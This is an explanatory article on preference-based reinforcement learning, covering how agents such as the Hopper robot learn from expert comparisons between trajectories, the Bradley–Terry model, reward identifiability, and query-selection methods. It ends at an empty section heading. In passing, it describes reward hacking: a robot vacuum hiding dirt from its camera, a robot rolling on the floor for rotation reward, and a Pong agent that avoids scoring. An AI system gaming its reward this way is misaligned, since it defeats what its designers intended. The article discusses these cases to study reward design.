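# Learning policies from a small number of expert comparisons between trajectories

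## How can an agent learn from a few judgements of its behaviour?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from comparisons between pieces of its own behaviour. An expert watches two of the agent's attempts and picks the better one, and an algorithm uses many such choices to change how the agent acts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The survey uses "reinforcement learning from human feedback", now the more familiar term, for a broader category that also includes learning from numerical scores, corrections and remarks in plain language.

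The problem is hard because the algorithm gets so little feedback. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm receives a number after every action, often for millions of actions. Here the algorithm receives only a few hundred judgements about which of two trajectories is better, and it has to work out from them how the agent should act in situations the expert never saw.

### A robot learning a backflip

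In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. Hopper is also the example used in this section.

Time in the simulator advances in short steps. The *state* at each step is a list of numbers describing the robot's situation: its joint angles, the height and tilt of its body, and how fast each of these is changing. The *action* is what the robot does next, which here means how hard it drives each joint. The simulator computes the next state from the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In recent work, it is usually a neural network. Most policies assign a probability to each possible action, and the agent samples one accordingly.

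A *trajectory* is the ordered record of every state and action as the policy runs from a starting position for, say, ten seconds. A *segment* is a piece of that trajectory, perhaps a second and a half long, which the expert sees as a video clip.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, high for what the designer wants and low for what she doesn't. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. This sum often discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward h steps away by γ^h for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all the chance events in the policy and the world.

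### Why compare, when one could specify or demonstrate?

Suppose we try to write a reward function for a backflip. If we reward only backward rotation, the robot may learn to roll about on the floor. If we reward only height, it may learn to jump without turning, and if we reward only landing upright, it may learn to stand still. Combining these rewards requires choosing a weight for each, and small changes in the weights can produce very different behaviour.

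Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) list four such difficulties in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The agent may collect the reward without doing the task, as when a robot vacuum cleaner covers dirt to hide it from its camera. The reward usually has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these two purposes conflict. Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient, seem to call for an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms cannot handle. When aims compete, the designer may not know what trade-off she wants until she sees the resulting behaviour.

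An agent can also learn from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a reward function from examples of the task done well. But some tasks are too hard to demonstrate, and nobody can steer Hopper's joints through a backflip by hand. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that agents that learn from demonstrations struggle to exceed the demonstrator's skill, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do.

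A comparison asks much less. The expert has only to recognise the better of two attempts. ("Expert" is a term of art here. Other writers say teacher, rater, annotator or oracle, and the person may have no special skill at all.)

Christiano and colleagues found that people could be consistent much more easily when comparing attempts than when giving absolute scores. A mark out of ten carries more information than a choice between two attempts, but Wirth and colleagues note that people may not convey that extra information reliably. To judge between two single actions, such as whether to bend the knee harder now, the expert has to foresee where each would lead, whereas with two stretches of behaviour she can look at the outcome. But the algorithm must then work out which of the many actions in a stretch earned the preference, which reinforcement learning researchers call the credit assignment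 problem.

### The loop and its two costs

Learning proceeds in a cycle:

1. **Generate.** The agent runs its current policy and stores the trajectories.
2. **Select.** The algorithm picks two trajectories, or two segments, and shows them to the expert. This is a *preference query*, and the total number of queries the agent may ask is its *query budget*.
3. **Compare.** The expert picks one, calls it a tie, or declares that she can't compare them, in which case the algorithm usually throws the pair away.
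4. **Update.** The algorithm revises the policy in the light of the answers. Most methods do this in two moves: they fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts a reward for each state and action, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on the predictions. Some skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly.

The new policy then generates new trajectories, and the cycle repeats. The stages can overlap, so the robot can keep practising while the expert reviews clips.

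The cycle uses environment steps, which are the moments of experience the agent gathers by acting, and expert answers. Environment steps take computing time in a simulator, and on a physical robot they take hours and cause wear. Expert answers take human attention. Wirth and colleagues observe that a trajectory is often easier to obtain than an expert's answer, so it makes sense to generate far more trajectories than anyone will judge. Unjudged trajectories are still useful because they contain information about how the world responds to actions, and a reward model can score them without the expert.

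Up to a point, an algorithm can ask the expert fewer questions by using more experience, or use less experience by asking more questions. It can fully train a policy on its current estimate of the expert's preferences before asking the next question. This tends to save questions, but early estimates are poor, so much of the training goes towards a goal the expert doesn't have. It can instead ask after every small change to the policy, which wastes less experience but may require more answers. Many of the algorithms in the survey ignored the difference in effort between collecting experience and getting an expert's answer, and asked the expert about every trajectory they produced.

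Sparse feedback, the subject here, means that the expert judges only a few of the trajectories. It is independent of sparse reward, which in most of reinforcement learning means a reward that rarely differs from zero. For example, a robot that gets 1 for a completed backflip and 0 for anything else can practise for days without receiving any reward. When feedback is sparse, the hidden standard behind the expert's answers may still separate good from bad at every step, and a reward model trained on even a few answers gives the agent a predicted reward at every step. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for these methods, uses tasks whose underlying reward is dense so that the difficulty of finding any reward at all does not affect the results.

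### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from a choice, an algorithm needs some assumption about how choices arise. Nearly all the work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each segment has a hidden score, that the score is the sum of the rewards along the segment, and that the expert tends to pick the higher score but sometimes doesn't. Write R(A) and R(B) for the summed rewards of segments A and B. Then:

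P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose clip A shows Hopper turning most of the way over and its rewards sum to 3, while clip B shows a feeble hop and its rewards sum to 1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that the expert will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If the sums were equal, the probability would be 0.5. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

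In practice, the choices are known and the rewards are not, so the algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Here the penalty is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, if the expert chooses A, and about 2.13 if she chooses B. If she chooses B, fitting moves the predicted scores of the two clips closer together or swaps their order.

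Lee and colleagues multiply the rewards by a constant β, which represents how reliably the expert follows them. At β = 0 her answers are random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the clip with the higher total reward. For our two clips, the probability that she chooses that clip is about 0.73 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.99 at β = 3.

These are substantial assumptions about people. One is that the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap between the clips widens. But real raters sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers our 0.88 to about 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

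The other assumption, that a judgement is a sum of scores for single moments, seems to us non-specialists the more doubtful of the two. In the backflip example, a robot that has just landed after a full turn may be in exactly the same state as one that has just landed after a plain hop. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't score those two landings differently. It has to reward the moments when the robot is upside down in the air, which may not amount to the same thing. Wirth and colleagues warn that splitting a judgement into scores for single steps becomes error-prone when the expert's standard depends on more than the state available to the agent.

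### What the answers leave open

If the two clips each last 30 steps, adding 5 to the reward at every step raises their sums from 3 and 1 to 153 and 151. The difference is still 2, so the predicted probability is still 0.88. In general, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds 30c to both sums, so their difference does not change. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by a constant, no matter how many comparisons are made or how carefully they are chosen.

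Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if every attempt lasts equally long, because every trajectory's return changes by the same amount. It can matter a great deal if an attempt ends when the robot falls over. With 5 extra points per step, staying upright for as long as possible may earn a higher return than risking a flip. With 5 points fewer, falling over at once may be the best plan. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant. If B had lasted only 20 steps, the sums with 5 extra points per step would be 153 for A and 101 for B, and the model would give A a probability of nearly 1 of being preferred, instead of 0.88.

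Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this kind of ambiguity goes, on the generous supposition of unlimited data and an expert who errs exactly as Bradley–Terry prescribes. If she compares whole trajectories from the start, her answers leave room for any change known as potential shaping, provided that it treats all starting states alike. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory the additions cancel in sequence until only the term for the starting state remains, so the ranking of trajectories does not change, and neither does the best policy. (A constant bonus c is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. The definition requires Φ to be zero in states where an attempt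 ends, which is why the bonus stops being harmless once the robot can fall over.)

If the expert compares fragments of every length, including single steps against empty fragments, there is no ambiguity about the reward for any physically possible move. For example, the expert prefers a step with a reward of 2 to an empty fragment 88% of the time, so the reward can be worked out from that frequency.

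An expert who never errs reveals less than one who sometimes does, because her answers give only the order of the trajectories, not the distances between them. Suppose she ranks a clean backflip above a hop and a hop above a crash. One policy always hops, and another lands the backflip half the time and crashes the other half. The second policy is better only if she prefers the backflip to the hop by more than she prefers the hop to the crash, which her ranking doesn't show. A Bradley–Terry expert's occasional mistakes do give information about these distances, because she makes more of them when the options are close.

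All of this assumes unlimited data. With only a few dozen answers, far more reward functions fit the data equally well, and they may recommend quite different policies. However, the agent only needs to rule out enough reward functions that the remaining ones roughly agree on how to act, even if it can't tell which one is true.

### Simulated experts and real ones

In most experiments, a program called a *simulated expert* answers the queries instead of a person. The researchers take a task that already has a reward function, called the *true reward*, and hide that function from the agent. For each query, the simulated expert adds up the true rewards in each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. Wirth and colleagues found in 2017 that nearly all experiments derived their preferences from known returns in this way. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for coping with wrong answers,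 still tests on the simulated experts that Lee and colleagues defined.

Researchers have two good reasons to let a program make the comparisons. A program answers instantly and for free, so they can repeat an experiment ten times with different random seeds and compare a dozen variants. They can also measure how well the method works by dividing the return of the finished policy by the return of a policy trained on the true reward. A result of 0.9 means that comparisons alone recovered nine tenths of the performance. This ratio can't be calculated for Hopper's backflip, which had no true reward function, so researchers can only judge the result by watching the video.

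The drawback is that this is somewhat circular, because a program that picks the larger sum satisfies, by construction, the assumption that preferences come from summed rewards. Its answers also aren't affected by fatigue or changing standards for a good hop, and they reflect differences too small for a person to see in a short clip. Lee and colleagues call it unrealistic to evaluate only with such an ideal expert. They also test with programs that err in various ways, but those programs still base their answers on a reward function.

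We also cannot assume that human labels are just a program's labels with noise added. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tests several methods with both kinds of label. One of the rival methods did markedly worse with the program's labels than with human ones, while others performed about the same with both. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a ranking of methods obtained with simulated experts may not hold when people provide the labels.

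### Answers during training, or beforehand

The loop above is *online*, meaning that the expert answers questions while the agent learns, and each round of questions is about the agent's current behaviour. The *offline* alternative is to collect all the answers first, then train the agent on that fixed set.

Offline collection is convenient because the expert can answer in one sitting and other researchers can reuse her answers. But the clips show only early behaviour. If Hopper's first policy just twitches and falls over, the expert's answers rank different ways of falling. A reward model fitted to them may score falls accurately but give arbitrary scores to flips, and as the policy improves, it starts to behave in ways the answers don't cover. On the video game Pong, with simulated answers gathered only at the start, Christiano and colleagues sometimes got an agent that avoided losing points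 but never tried to score, and so played endless rallies.

"Offline" can also have a stricter meaning. In the Pong case, the judgements were fixed but the agent could still play. In other work, the trajectories are fixed too, and the algorithm must compute a policy from a stored collection without taking any new steps. It therefore can't test a doubtful policy or request new judgements about it.

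## How can a few dozen comparisons identify a good policy?

Teaching Hopper to backflip took 900 comparisons. Between 2011 and 2014, two research groups, at Université Paris-Sud and Oregon State University, trained controllers for simpler tasks with a few dozen comparisons, and sometimes fewer than ten.

A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, so 20 choices can distinguish at most 2^20 possibilities, or about a million. A neural network with 121 weights would have 2^121 possible settings even if each weight could take only two values. The comparisons therefore can't identify a policy on their own. Either the policy has to come from a small family, or the comparisons have to determine something simpler, from which a computer can work out the policy.

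### Scoring behaviour instead of network weights

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) addresses a problem from swarm robotics, where many small robots must work together. Nobody can demonstrate the task from the position of one robot in the swarm, and simulators cope badly with large numbers of slightly different machines. However, an expert watching from outside could still compare the swarm's attempts.

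The robot had eight infrared sensors and two motors, connected by a neural network with 121 weights. A *utility* is a function that scores how much the expert would like something. Learning one directly from the network's weights works badly because a tiny change in one weight may turn the robot left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes everything it does afterward. The expert can therefore give opposite judgments of two nearly identical networks.

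So the algorithm scores what the robot did. At each time step the robot records its sensor and motor values. If they are close to an existing cluster of values, the step counts towards that cluster, and otherwise they start a new one. A trajectory then becomes a list of fractions, such as 20% of the time in cluster 1 and 50% in cluster 2. Nobody has to tell the robot what a wall or a target is. The utility is a weighted sum of these fractions:

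U(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the share of time in cluster i, and wᵢ is a weight the algorithm must learn. This is close to the summed reward of the Bradley–Terry model, with one reward for each cluster.

The expert places each new trajectory in a ranking of the earlier ones. Whenever she ranks B above A, the algorithm looks for weights that make U(B) at least 1 higher than U(A). It chooses the weights that minimize the sum of their squares plus a penalty for any margin that falls short.

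Suppose there are three clusters, which a person would label "facing a wall", "open floor" and "at the target". Trajectory A spends fractions 0.5, 0.5 and 0 of its time in them, trajectory B spends 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the expert prefers B. The smallest weights that put B ahead by 1 are −1.67, 0 and 1.67. From this one comparison, the algorithm learns that time at the wall is bad and time at the target is good, but it learns nothing about the open floor, because both trajectories spent the same share of their time there.

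A cluster that no trajectory has visited gets a weight of zero, so the utility doesn't reward the robot for finding new ones. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. If a new trajectory visits *a* clusters that an old one missed, misses *b* clusters that the old one visited, and shares *c* clusters with it, the difference between them is (a + b − c)/√((a + c)(b + c)). This is −1 when both visited the same clusters and at least 2 when they have none in common. The bonus depends on the difference between the new trajectory and the most similar one the expert has already seen. Its weight grows after a new attempt beats the previous one and shrinks after a failure.

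Between questions, the robot tries random variations of its best network and scores each by utility plus bonus. In a maze task, it tried seven variations at a time for ten rounds and showed the expert only the winner, so it made about 70 unwatched runs before each judgement.

The experiments took place in a simulator, with a program as the expert. On average over 41 repetitions, the robot reached the far end of the maze after the expert had seen 39 trajectories. When the expert judged every candidate directly, with no learned utility to filter them, it had to see 140. In a task where two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned utility reduced the number of trajectories the expert had to see about tenfold. When Akrour and colleagues fitted the utility to the network's weights instead of the clusters, the advantage in the maze disappeared.

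These figures make the method look slightly better than it is. A complete ranking of 39 trajectories contains more information than 39 yes-or-no answers, since sorting 39 items can take more than 150 pairwise comparisons. On a 4-by-4 grid, a search that ignored the expert's preferences and only sought new behaviour found an optimal policy after 20 trajectories, while the preference method needed about 30. A learned utility is worth having only when the space is too large for the robot to find an optimal policy by chance.

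### Keeping every utility that fits

A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the expert's feedback to one bit per trajectory, indicating whether she thinks the new attempt beats the best one so far. They also replaced the bonus for unfamiliar behaviour with a calculation of which attempt would be most useful to show her.

The 2011 method chooses a single set of weights after each answer. But a vast range of weights fits five answers about a few hundred clusters, and there is no particular reason to think the smallest are right. APRIL instead works with the set of all utilities that agree with the answers so far, called the *version space*. Each new answer removes the utilities that would have ranked the pair the other way. The set is unlikely to become empty, even if the expert sometimes errs, because she answers far fewer questions than there are clusters.

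To choose what to show next, the algorithm considers what it will have after she answers. She will pick the better of the two trajectories, and the agent will keep the one she picks. For a candidate trajectory u and a current best u*, the *expected utility of selection* is

EUS(u) = average over the remaining utilities of max(U(u), U(u*))

The idea comes from online recommendation systems, where a program offers a customer several items and learns from her choice.

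Suppose that only three utilities remain and that they are equally likely. The current best trajectory scores 0.5 under each of them. The algorithm can show the expert one of three candidates:

| Trajectory | Utility 1 | Utility 2 | Utility 3 | Mean score | Expected best after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current best | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | |
| Gamble | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
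| Safe improvement | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Near-copy | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gamble has the lowest mean score, so an algorithm that showed the expert the trajectory with the highest mean would never choose it. But if utility 1 is true, the expert will prefer the gamble and the agent will hold a trajectory worth 1.0. If utility 2 or 3 is true, she will reject it, and the agent will have used one question but will still hold a trajectory worth 0.5. The expected value of the agent's best trajectory after the question is therefore (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.67.

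The safe improvement would win under all three utilities, so the expert's answer would rule none of them out. The near-copy, like the gamble, beats the current best under utility 1 and loses under the other two, so an error-free answer about it would give the algorithm as much information about her preferences. Yet the near-copy hardly raises the expected best, so it would do little to help find a policy she likes. Akrour and colleagues cared about the utility only as a means to finding such a policy.

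With hundreds of weights, nobody can average over all the utilities in the set. APRIL replaces the average with two ranking problems of the kind the 2011 method already solved:

1. Pretend that the expert has preferred the candidate, add that answer to her real ones, and fit the weights. Call the resulting utility U⁺.
2. Pretend that she has preferred the current best, and fit the weights again. Call this utility U⁻.
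3. Note how high the minimum of each fit's objective is, counting both the size of the weights and the penalties. Call these values F⁺ and F⁻. A high value means that the pretended answer sits awkwardly with the real ones, so few utilities agree with it.
4. Score the candidate as U⁺(u)/F⁺ + U⁻(u*)/F⁻.

Each fitted utility represents all the utilities that agree with one of the two answers, and 1/F roughly measures how probable that answer is. Since the same policy can produce different trajectories, the algorithm averages the score over several of them. The known guarantees for the exact criterion do not apply to this approximation.

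In a test on artificial data with 1,000 candidates and a hidden utility, the approximation worked about as well as an estimate from 10,000 sampled utilities. Both were better than random selection, but random selection caught up as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

Akrour and colleagues then tried APRIL on two standard problems. In mountain car, a car with an engine too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed. In the cancer problem, the policy sets a drug dose every month for a year. The drug shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the simulated expert preferred the patient with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 weights.

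Inverse reinforcement learning, the baseline, started with a demonstration and found the best policy after about seven rounds on the mountain car task and two on the cancer task. APRIL had no demonstration and caught up after about 15 rounds on both, averaged over 101 repetitions. A general-purpose optimiser given the same number of trajectories never caught up.

The fifteen yes-or-no answers only had to point the utility in roughly the right direction. They could not have determined the network's 397 weights by themselves, because fifteen answers can separate at most 32,768 cases, far fewer than the possible settings of those weights. The search through the weights happened between the questions, on trajectories that the expert never saw.

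### Searching for the expert's own policy

In the same year, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, took the other approach to learning from few comparisons. It used policies of only 12 to 100 numbers each, small enough for the algorithm to maintain a probability distribution over the policies themselves.

Their expert also has an easier job than Akrour's, who watches entire attempts, each 2,000 time steps long in the maze. Their expert compares two short clips that start from the same state, and most clips last only 10 steps. The method assumes that she has a *target policy* in mind, even if she can't carry it out or write it down, and that she prefers the clip that looks more like it.

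The distance between two trajectories is the gap between their states plus the gap between their actions, added up over the time steps. Let d(A) be the average distance between clip A and what the target policy would have done from the same starting point. Then:

P(expert prefers A to B) = Φ((d(B) − d(A))/σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the clips are equally close to the target. This is a *probit* model. The number σ sets how often the expert makes mistakes. With σ = 1, d(A) = 2 and d(B) = 3, the expert chooses A with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84. The Bradley–Terry curve has much the same shape and would give 0.73 for a difference in summed reward of 1.

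The shape of the curve matters much less than the distances that go into it. Suppose the target policy gets the mountain car out of the valley by first reversing up the left slope. A clip that starts by going right may lead to the top just as quickly, but it counts as far from the target. A clip that performs the target's manoeuvre a few steps late also counts as far. An expert who only wants the car out of the valley would not judge clips this way. Christiano and colleagues, who borrowed much of the query format, were unsure in 2017 whether the method could work with real human answers or extend to complex tasks.

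The algorithm starts with a bell-shaped distribution that favours policies with small parameters. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every policy by the chance that an expert with that policy as her target would have given the same answer, which produces the posterior. No formula describes the posterior's shape, so the algorithm samples from it with a random walk, using the posterior's slope to steer towards policies that fit the answers. It returns the most probable policy from a large set of samples.

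The algorithm needs a good simulator that can start from any state, because it checks how well a policy explains an answer by running the policy many times from the clip's starting state. The 2011 method was designed to work without a simulator. The algorithm also needs sensible starting states, which someone who knows the task has to provide.

Wilson and colleagues gave two rules for choosing questions.

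*Query by disagreement* draws a starting state and two policies from the posterior, then simulates both policies. If their trajectories differ by more than a threshold, the expert compares them. If not, the algorithm draws again, and after enough failures it uses the pair that differed most. The expert therefore rarely has to choose between two trajectories that look the same.

*Expected belief change* is more selective. It generates many candidate pairs in the same way and calculates how far each possible answer would move the posterior. It then weights these movements by the probability of each answer and picks the pair with the largest total. Suppose that only two policies remain, each with probability 0.5. If the expert's target is the first policy, she will choose clip A with probability 0.9, and if it is the second, with probability 0.1. Whichever clip she chooses, the probabilities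 become 0.9 and 0.1, a total change of 0.8. Now take a pair where both policies give A a probability of 0.5. Her answer is as unpredictable as it could be, but it changes nothing. A good question is one on which the remaining policies make different predictions. (Researchers are still refining such rules. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose whole batches of comparisons with methods from the statistical design of experiments.)

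A program again played the expert. It knew a good hand-made policy for each of four tasks and answered by the same distance rule that the algorithm assumed. The results varied a good deal from task to task:

- On mountain car, the agent needed more than 500 random queries to match what it achieved with 50 chosen by expected belief change.
- On cart-pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, selection also helped a great deal.
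- On acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand, selection made little difference, because 25 random queries were already enough.
- On a bicycle-balancing task, the rules did only slightly better than chance selection.

A plausible explanation for the mountain car result is that large regions of the policy space produce nearly identical behaviour, so random pairs tended to look alike and later questions repeated earlier ones. The bicycle task did not have this problem. Wilson and colleagues started every clip from a nearly upright position, where bad riding is easy to see and decent policies are not rare.

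However, some of the tenfold saving may come from the distribution the policies were drawn from. The random queries used policies from the initial distribution, before any answers, whereas both selection rules drew theirs from the posterior. As learning went on, the expert therefore saw increasingly competent attempts under the selection rules but still saw arbitrary ones under the random strategy. This would fit with expected belief change being only slightly better than query by disagreement, despite taking roughly ten times as much computation. A comparison with random pairs from the posterior would have separated the effect of the distribution from that of the selection rule.

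### When the expert makes mistakes

APRIL treats every answer as correct. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) reports that this assumption failed on a physical robot. If one wrong answer removes the true utility from the set of candidate utilities, no later answer can restore it.

Their remedy was to replace the set with a probability distribution over utilities and to give the expert a margin of error, δ. When the gap in utility between two trajectories exceeds δ, she always answers correctly. Below that, her chance of answering correctly falls steadily towards 0.5 as the gap closes. The algorithm doesn't know δ, so it treats every value from 0 to some maximum M as equally likely and averages over them. For a gap z between 0 and M, the probability that she picks the better trajectory is then

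1/2 + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/z))

With M = 1 and a gap of 0.25, this is about 0.80. A mistake now makes the true utility less probable without ruling it out, as long as the gap is smaller than M. The algorithm also draws a new δ for each answer, so one bad mistake doesn't make it treat the expert as always unreliable.

The robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled machine with a camera, and it had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. The authors acted as the experts. They triggered the e-puck's front sensors to answer "better", its back sensors for "worse" and its side sensors for "neither". In each of the five runs, the robot had a policy that reached the target after five answers. In one run the expert got the third answer wrong, and the weight for having nothing in sight rose above all the others. The policy got worse, then recovered one round later.

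Real people gave these answers about a real robot, though they knew exactly how the algorithm worked. The camera's view was divided into 16 states with five allowed actions in each, which makes 5^16, or about 150 billion, policies. Five answers with three options each can distinguish only 243 cases, so the rest of the information came from a ready-made model of the robot's movements. For any utility, the algorithm could use this model to compute the best policy without moving the robot or asking anyone. The answers only had to establish which of the 16 states were worth being in.

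The same method did poorly on a simulated grid with 25 states, where only three quarters of the runs had reached the goal after 60 answers from a program. Akrour and colleagues attributed this mainly to the fixed sample of utilities that represented the distribution. As answers accumulated, almost all of the sampled utilities became improbable, and the algorithm had no new ones to replace them.

### What a count of answers leaves out

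*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) kept this model of mistakes and improved the search for a trajectory to show. The algorithm first draws one plausible utility and finds the best policy for it. It then averages all the utilities under which that policy would beat the current best, and finds the best policy for the average. Repeating this second step never lowers the expected utility of selection, and the search settled in fewer than ten rounds in the paper's experiments. Each policy search uses a known utility, so standard reinforcement learning methods can perform it.

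Learning took two answers on average for cart-pole, 15 for the bicycle and 30 for a 25-state grid. A Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, learned to reach a target posture after 10 answers when its movements involved 13 states and after 24 when they involved 20. A program gave the answers for the grid and the cart-pole, but it is unclear from the description of the Nao experiment whether a person or a program did so there.

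Akrour and colleagues compare these results with those of the 2012 Bayesian method, which needed about 15 queries for cart-pole and 20 for the bicycle. The query counts overstate the improvement, because the demonstrations in *Programming by Feedback* were much longer. A cart-pole demonstration lasted 3,000 steps, while the Bayesian method showed clips of at most 20. A bicycle demonstration could last 30,000 steps, compared with clips of 300. Longer trajectories give the expert more information but take longer to watch. The cart-pole agent had also recorded 33,000 random movements beforehand, from which it learned how the cart and pole respond. Two answers were enough because the agent only had to learn from them which of nine regions of the state space the cart-pole should stay in.

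The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of human effort. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the APRIL line of work but used less than ten times as much human time, because their clips lasted one or two seconds.

*Programming by Feedback* also varied how error-prone the simulated expert was and how error-prone the algorithm assumed her to be. When the algorithm assumed she was less reliable than she was, she made more mistakes, even though her underlying reliability had not changed. An algorithm that gives little weight to her answers learns slowly from them, so it keeps showing her poor trajectories that are hard to tell apart, and she errs on those pairs. The risk of mistakes was highest in the early rounds for the same reason, because every attempt is bad and the differences are slight. It would be worth knowing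 whether people behave in the same way.

It is doubtful how far these methods carry over to harder tasks, because they depend on the tasks being small. In the 2011 method, the number of clusters grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the robot's sensors and motors can vary. If the clustering distinguishes ten levels in each dimension, two dimensions give 100 clusters and ten give ten billion, nearly all of which the robot will never visit. The Bayesian method has to simulate every policy it considers, and the later Akrour methods need someone to divide the world into a few states or features in advance. According to Christiano and colleagues, the continuous tasks in the APRIL line of work had four degrees of freedom, while their own simulated robots had dozens. They replaced the hand-made description with a neural network reward model, which took hundreds of answers where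 the earlier methods had used dozens.

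## How does a learned reward extend a few hundred answers to millions of steps?

Christiano and colleagues' reward model is a neural network that can score every step the agent takes once it fits the expert's answers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, reports that Hopper gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience while learning its backflip. Each of the 900 comparisons showed two 1.5-second clips, so the expert saw at most 45 minutes of that experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

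### From a judgement of a clip to a score for each step

A clip of that length contains 15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot, and the expert never says which steps led to her choice.

In the example of clips A and B, the predicted rewards sum to 3 and 1, and the model gives A a probability of 0.88. If the expert picks A, a small rise in the predicted reward at any step of A lowers the penalty by 0.12 times the size of the rise, and an equal drop at any step of B lowers it by the same amount. Fitting therefore pushes the predicted reward up at every step of the preferred clip and down at every step of the other, with equal strength. If she picks B, the pushes reverse and are about seven times as strong, because 0.88 replaces 0.12, so an answer changes the model more when the model gave it a lower probability.

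It takes many comparisons to separate the step that earned a preference from the steps around it. They can be combined because the network tends to give similar scores to similar states. Standing on the ground occurs in both preferred and rejected clips, so the increases and decreases in its score largely cancel. Being upside down in the air occurs mostly in preferred clips, so its score rises. But if Hopper happened to drift left in every preferred clip, the comparisons couldn't distinguish drifting from flipping, and the network might reward both.

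The expert can also call A and B equally good. The penalty for a tie is the average of the penalties for the two possible choices. It is about 1.13 when the sums differ by 2 and falls to 0.69 when they are equal, so training on a tie moves the two sums closer together.

### Training the reward model and the policy together

The loop runs as three parallel processes. One collects trajectories and improves the policy, another sends pairs of clips to a person, and the third refits the reward model to the person's answers. None of them waits for the others, so the reward for a given movement can change during training.

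Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that could handle a changing reward. They trained the robots with trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy, and the game-playing agents with advantage actor-critic. Both are *on-policy*, meaning they learn from experience the current policy has just gathered and then discard it, so old rewards don't mix with new ones. They also gave the robots a bonus for varying their actions, because a policy that has settled into one habit may explore too little when the reward changes.

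A neural network can easily memorise a few hundred answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward networks, each on its own random draw from the answers, and averaged their predictions. They held back about 37% of the answers from each network to test it. They then adjusted a penalty on large weights until the network's loss on the held-back answers was between 1.1 and 1.5 times its loss on the answers it had trained on. (The spread between the three networks also guided the choice of questions, though on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.)

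Before averaging the three networks, Christiano and colleagues put their rewards on a common scale so that a network with rewards ten times larger than the others' would not dominate. They also shifted the rewards to have a mean of zero, which fixes the constant that the expert's answers leave undetermined. This shift was harmless because attempts could not end early. They had removed early endings for a separate reason: if an attempt stops when the robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task without the expert's answers. Instead, the attempt continued after a fall, and the true reward included a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the answers.

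The allowance for random answers, which caps every prediction at 0.95, also limits the penalty when the expert answers by mistake. Suppose the predicted sums differ by 10 and the expert presses the wrong key. The penalty is about 10 under the plain Bradley–Terry model and keeps growing with the gap, but it never exceeds 3 with the allowance.

Questions were most frequent at the start of training because the agent needs a usable reward early on, but some had to be saved for its later behaviour. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed a policy that hadn't learned anything yet. The rate of questions then fell in proportion to 2/(T + 2), where T is the number of steps so far in millions, so it had halved by two million steps and halved again by six million. For the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers so that new answers would have enough influence.

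The exact schedule of answers may not matter much. In the B-Pref tests, Lee and colleagues gave a later algorithm the same number of simulated answers, either spread evenly, concentrated early or concentrated late. In most tasks, neither uneven schedule did much better than the even one.

### Eight robots and 700 answers

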